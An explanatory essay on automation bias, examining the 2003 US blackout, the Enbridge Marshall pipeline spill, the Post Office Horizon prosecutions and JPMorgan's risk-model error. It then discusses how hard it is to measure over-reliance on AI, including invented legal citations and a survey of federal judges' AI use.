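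They also had a much easier way to check. At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned to say that one of its lines to FirstEnergy had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator, who had seen no alarm, dismissed the report without investigating the discrepancy. A nuclear plant, the regional grid coordinator and others called later. There were also signs inside the control room, where several charts had gone flat and screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took as long as 59.

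This fits the stricter definition of automation bias, because the operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong and discounted reports of problems. They had some reason to doubt the alarm software, which had failed before, though not in the same way.

FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages when the two servers running the alarms failed at 14:41 and 14:54, but they didn't tell the control room operators. After restarting one server at 15:08, they assumed they had solved the problem and didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working. An operator told them at 15:42 that the alarms weren't working. The company could have set up an alarm to report that the alarm system had failed.

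*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, blamed the blackout on decisions and inaction by people and organisations. It rejected explanations limited to the failed software or the trees. Automation bias helps explain why the operators took so long to respond, but not why FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines.

### The Marshall pipeline spill

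An oil pipeline run by the company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. Several alarms immediately appeared in the company's control room in Edmonton, Canada, including one from leak-detection software that compares the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. The controllers attributed the alarms to causes other than a leak.

The staff blamed column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms in a pipe that isn't completely full. They restarted the pipeline twice the next morning. The NTSB's federal accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), attributes 81% of the 843,000 gallons spilled to those two restarts.

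During the first restart, an operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour into the pipeline. After almost an hour, the terminal at the other end had received only 71,000. Column separation was also an unlikely explanation near Marshall because the land there is fairly flat. The operator wondered aloud whether the pipeline was leaking, and after the second attempt he told a colleague, "Something about this feels wrong."

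Enbridge's procedures required the operator to stop if the supposed column separation lasted more than ten minutes. He had permission to continue, partly because a shift leader was using a draft procedure that allowed more time. On the next shift, another operator reviewed the data and noticed the sharp fall in pressure during the shutdown. A shift leader then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager thought it unnecessary and said that nobody had phoned to report a leak. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening. A gas-company worker alerted Enbridge at 11:17, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

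By a rough calculation, even a small chance of a rupture should have been enough to justify waiting for someone to inspect the pipeline before restarting it. The cleanup cost at least $767 million. If the restarts caused half of that and waiting would have cost $1 million, waiting was worthwhile if the chance of a rupture was above about 0.3%. A pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. That would still leave a 1% chance of a real leak, and the missing oil should have raised that estimate.

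The controllers under-relied on the software when they rejected correct alarms, but they also trusted it too much when an alarm cleared. The first leak alarm cleared within minutes, and two operators told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the low pressure. But these alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops moving.

The operators were also following a human expert. The analyst responsible for the leak-detection software told them that column separation had caused the alarms, and later called an alarm "false", but the software's alarms were correct. His explanation was familiar because the pipeline had experienced column separation three times in the previous year. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*, Canada's National Energy Board criticised the staff for not following approved procedures, and the NTSB also blamed inadequate training. Better training might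 have helped the operators challenge the analyst.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed that money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

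The branch managers were the first to notice the errors, but they couldn't see the detailed records they needed to prove them. The Post Office's investigators could request these records from Fujitsu, which built Horizon, but often didn't, even though the branch managers disputed the figures and could go to prison. The Court of Appeal described cases in which Horizon was essential to the prosecution and nobody had independent proof that any money was missing.

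English law made the problem worse because, from 2000, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence held mostly by the Post Office and Fujitsu. Judges and juries could therefore accept false figures without overlooking any evidence they had seen.

Automation bias may explain why some investigators treated a shortfall on a screen as proof of theft, but it is a poor explanation for what the Post Office did later. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that affected about 40 branches, and the notes of their meeting mention a possible impact on legal cases. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office still defended Horizon in court until 2019.

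People who worry that a bug could damage their legal cases have understood the evidence against the computer, so by that point institutional interest explains the Post Office's behaviour better than automation bias does. The Post Office needed its branches, the courts and the public to trust Horizon, and it recovered money from the people it accused. Errors that favoured the branches would help distinguish the two explanations. Investigators who simply trusted Horizon would have accepted those figures too, while investigators protecting the Post Office's money would have questioned them.

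### Financial analysis

There doesn't seem to be a well-established case of a financial analyst causing serious losses by accepting an AI tool's wrong answer. The closest famous example involves a spreadsheet. In 2012, the US bank JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, after its investment office had adopted a new model to measure trading risk. The bank's investigation found that the model divided the change between two rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the model would have calculated a 20% change when the correct answer was 40%.

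Someone could have found this mistake by recalculating a few cells. But the investment office had exceeded its risk limit and wanted a model that showed less risk, so its staff had a reason to accept the lower number even if they didn't trust the software. The error was also in how the bank measured its risk, and the traders would still have chosen their positions themselves.

The lack of a clear case doesn't show that analysts check AI advice carefully. A court publishes its reasons when it sanctions a lawyer, whereas an investment firm can correct an analyst's model privately. A wrong forecast may also look like bad luck, particularly if most other analysts made a similar one.

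### Why incidents don't give an error rate

Incident reports cover only some of the cases in which people accepted wrong advice and almost none in which they rejected it, so they can't be used to calculate an over-reliance rate. Nobody writes an accident report when a controller correctly investigates a leak alarm or correctly dismisses a false one.

The number of invented citations that nobody notices is also unknown. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public sees only the cases where someone got caught and a court reported it. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more cases than he had recorded. By November 2026, he had concluded, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His two remarks are compatible, because thousands of unrecorded fakes could still be a small share of all filings prepared with AI.

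KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. But someone who used AI to improve the wording may have found every citation without it. The figure also doesn't show whether lawyers or people representing themselves are more likely to file a fake citation, because that would require separate counts of the filings each group prepared with AI.

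Courts could measure the problem by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If they found fakes in ten of 2,000 filings by lawyers, the true rate would probably be between about 0.2% and 0.9%. Much of the work could be automatic, because Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, already offers developers a free tool that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million. Someone would still have to look up the citations that the tool couldn't find. The result would be the share of filings with invented citations, not an over-reliance rate.

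### Surveys of judges, lawyers, finance staff and operators

Surveys can reach people who have never had a reported failure. The best available example is a survey of US federal judges by researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association. They chose 502 judges at random in December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) replied. According to LawNext, 61.6% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The table shows what judges said they used AI for.

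| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Document review | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Allowing only for sampling error in a sample this size, the true share of judges who have used AI could be anywhere from about 53% to 71%. The judges who didn't reply add much more uncertainty. The share among all 502 would be 14% if none of them had used AI and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to respond.

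The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Asked about particular tools, 38.4% of judges reported never using any of them at work, but 50.9% said they didn't use AI in their work when asked about tasks. Some judges may not think of an AI feature in a familiar legal database as "using AI", or may have tried a tool once and not counted it.

Judges might also be reluctant to admit some uses. Only about two of the judges surveyed (1.8%) reported using AI to draft orders or opinions. Three judges interviewed for The Washington Post's *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* said they decide the case first and then use AI to help with drafting. One of them, Xavier Rodriguez, worked on the Northwestern survey. Deciding first doesn't ensure that a judge checks the citations in the draft.

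Many judges know little about how their staff use AI. In the survey, 45% said that others in their chambers didn't use it, but several were unsure. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The clerk was well placed to notice because she had already done the research, while someone who began with the AI's memo would have needed to look up the cases to find out.

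Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. In another, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI, up from 80% a year earlier. She gives no sample size or response rate for either survey, so the figures are only a rough guide.

There is less evidence on finance staff and control-room operators, and it comes mainly from small or unrepresentative groups, such as the accountants and TenneT operators described earlier. There appears to be no random-sample survey of financial analysts or control-room operators comparable to the one of federal judges.

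Even a perfect survey of AI use wouldn't measure reliance. A judge can use AI every day and rely on it appropriately by reading every case it finds, or use it once and over-rely on it by copying a false quotation. About 42% of the federal judges surveyed were concerned about AI's potential effect on the judiciary and 43% were optimistic, but these opinions don't show how carefully they check its work. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, even people's reports of their own reliance were a poor guide to their choices.

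Researchers could get closer to measuring reliance by adding a short task to a survey. They could show each lawyer or judge an AI-written paragraph with one invented citation, provide a link to a case database, and ask whether the paragraph was ready to file. They could then record who opened the database to check and who accepted the invented citation. Professionals might put less effort into a survey than into a real case, but the researchers would at least know that the citation was wrong.
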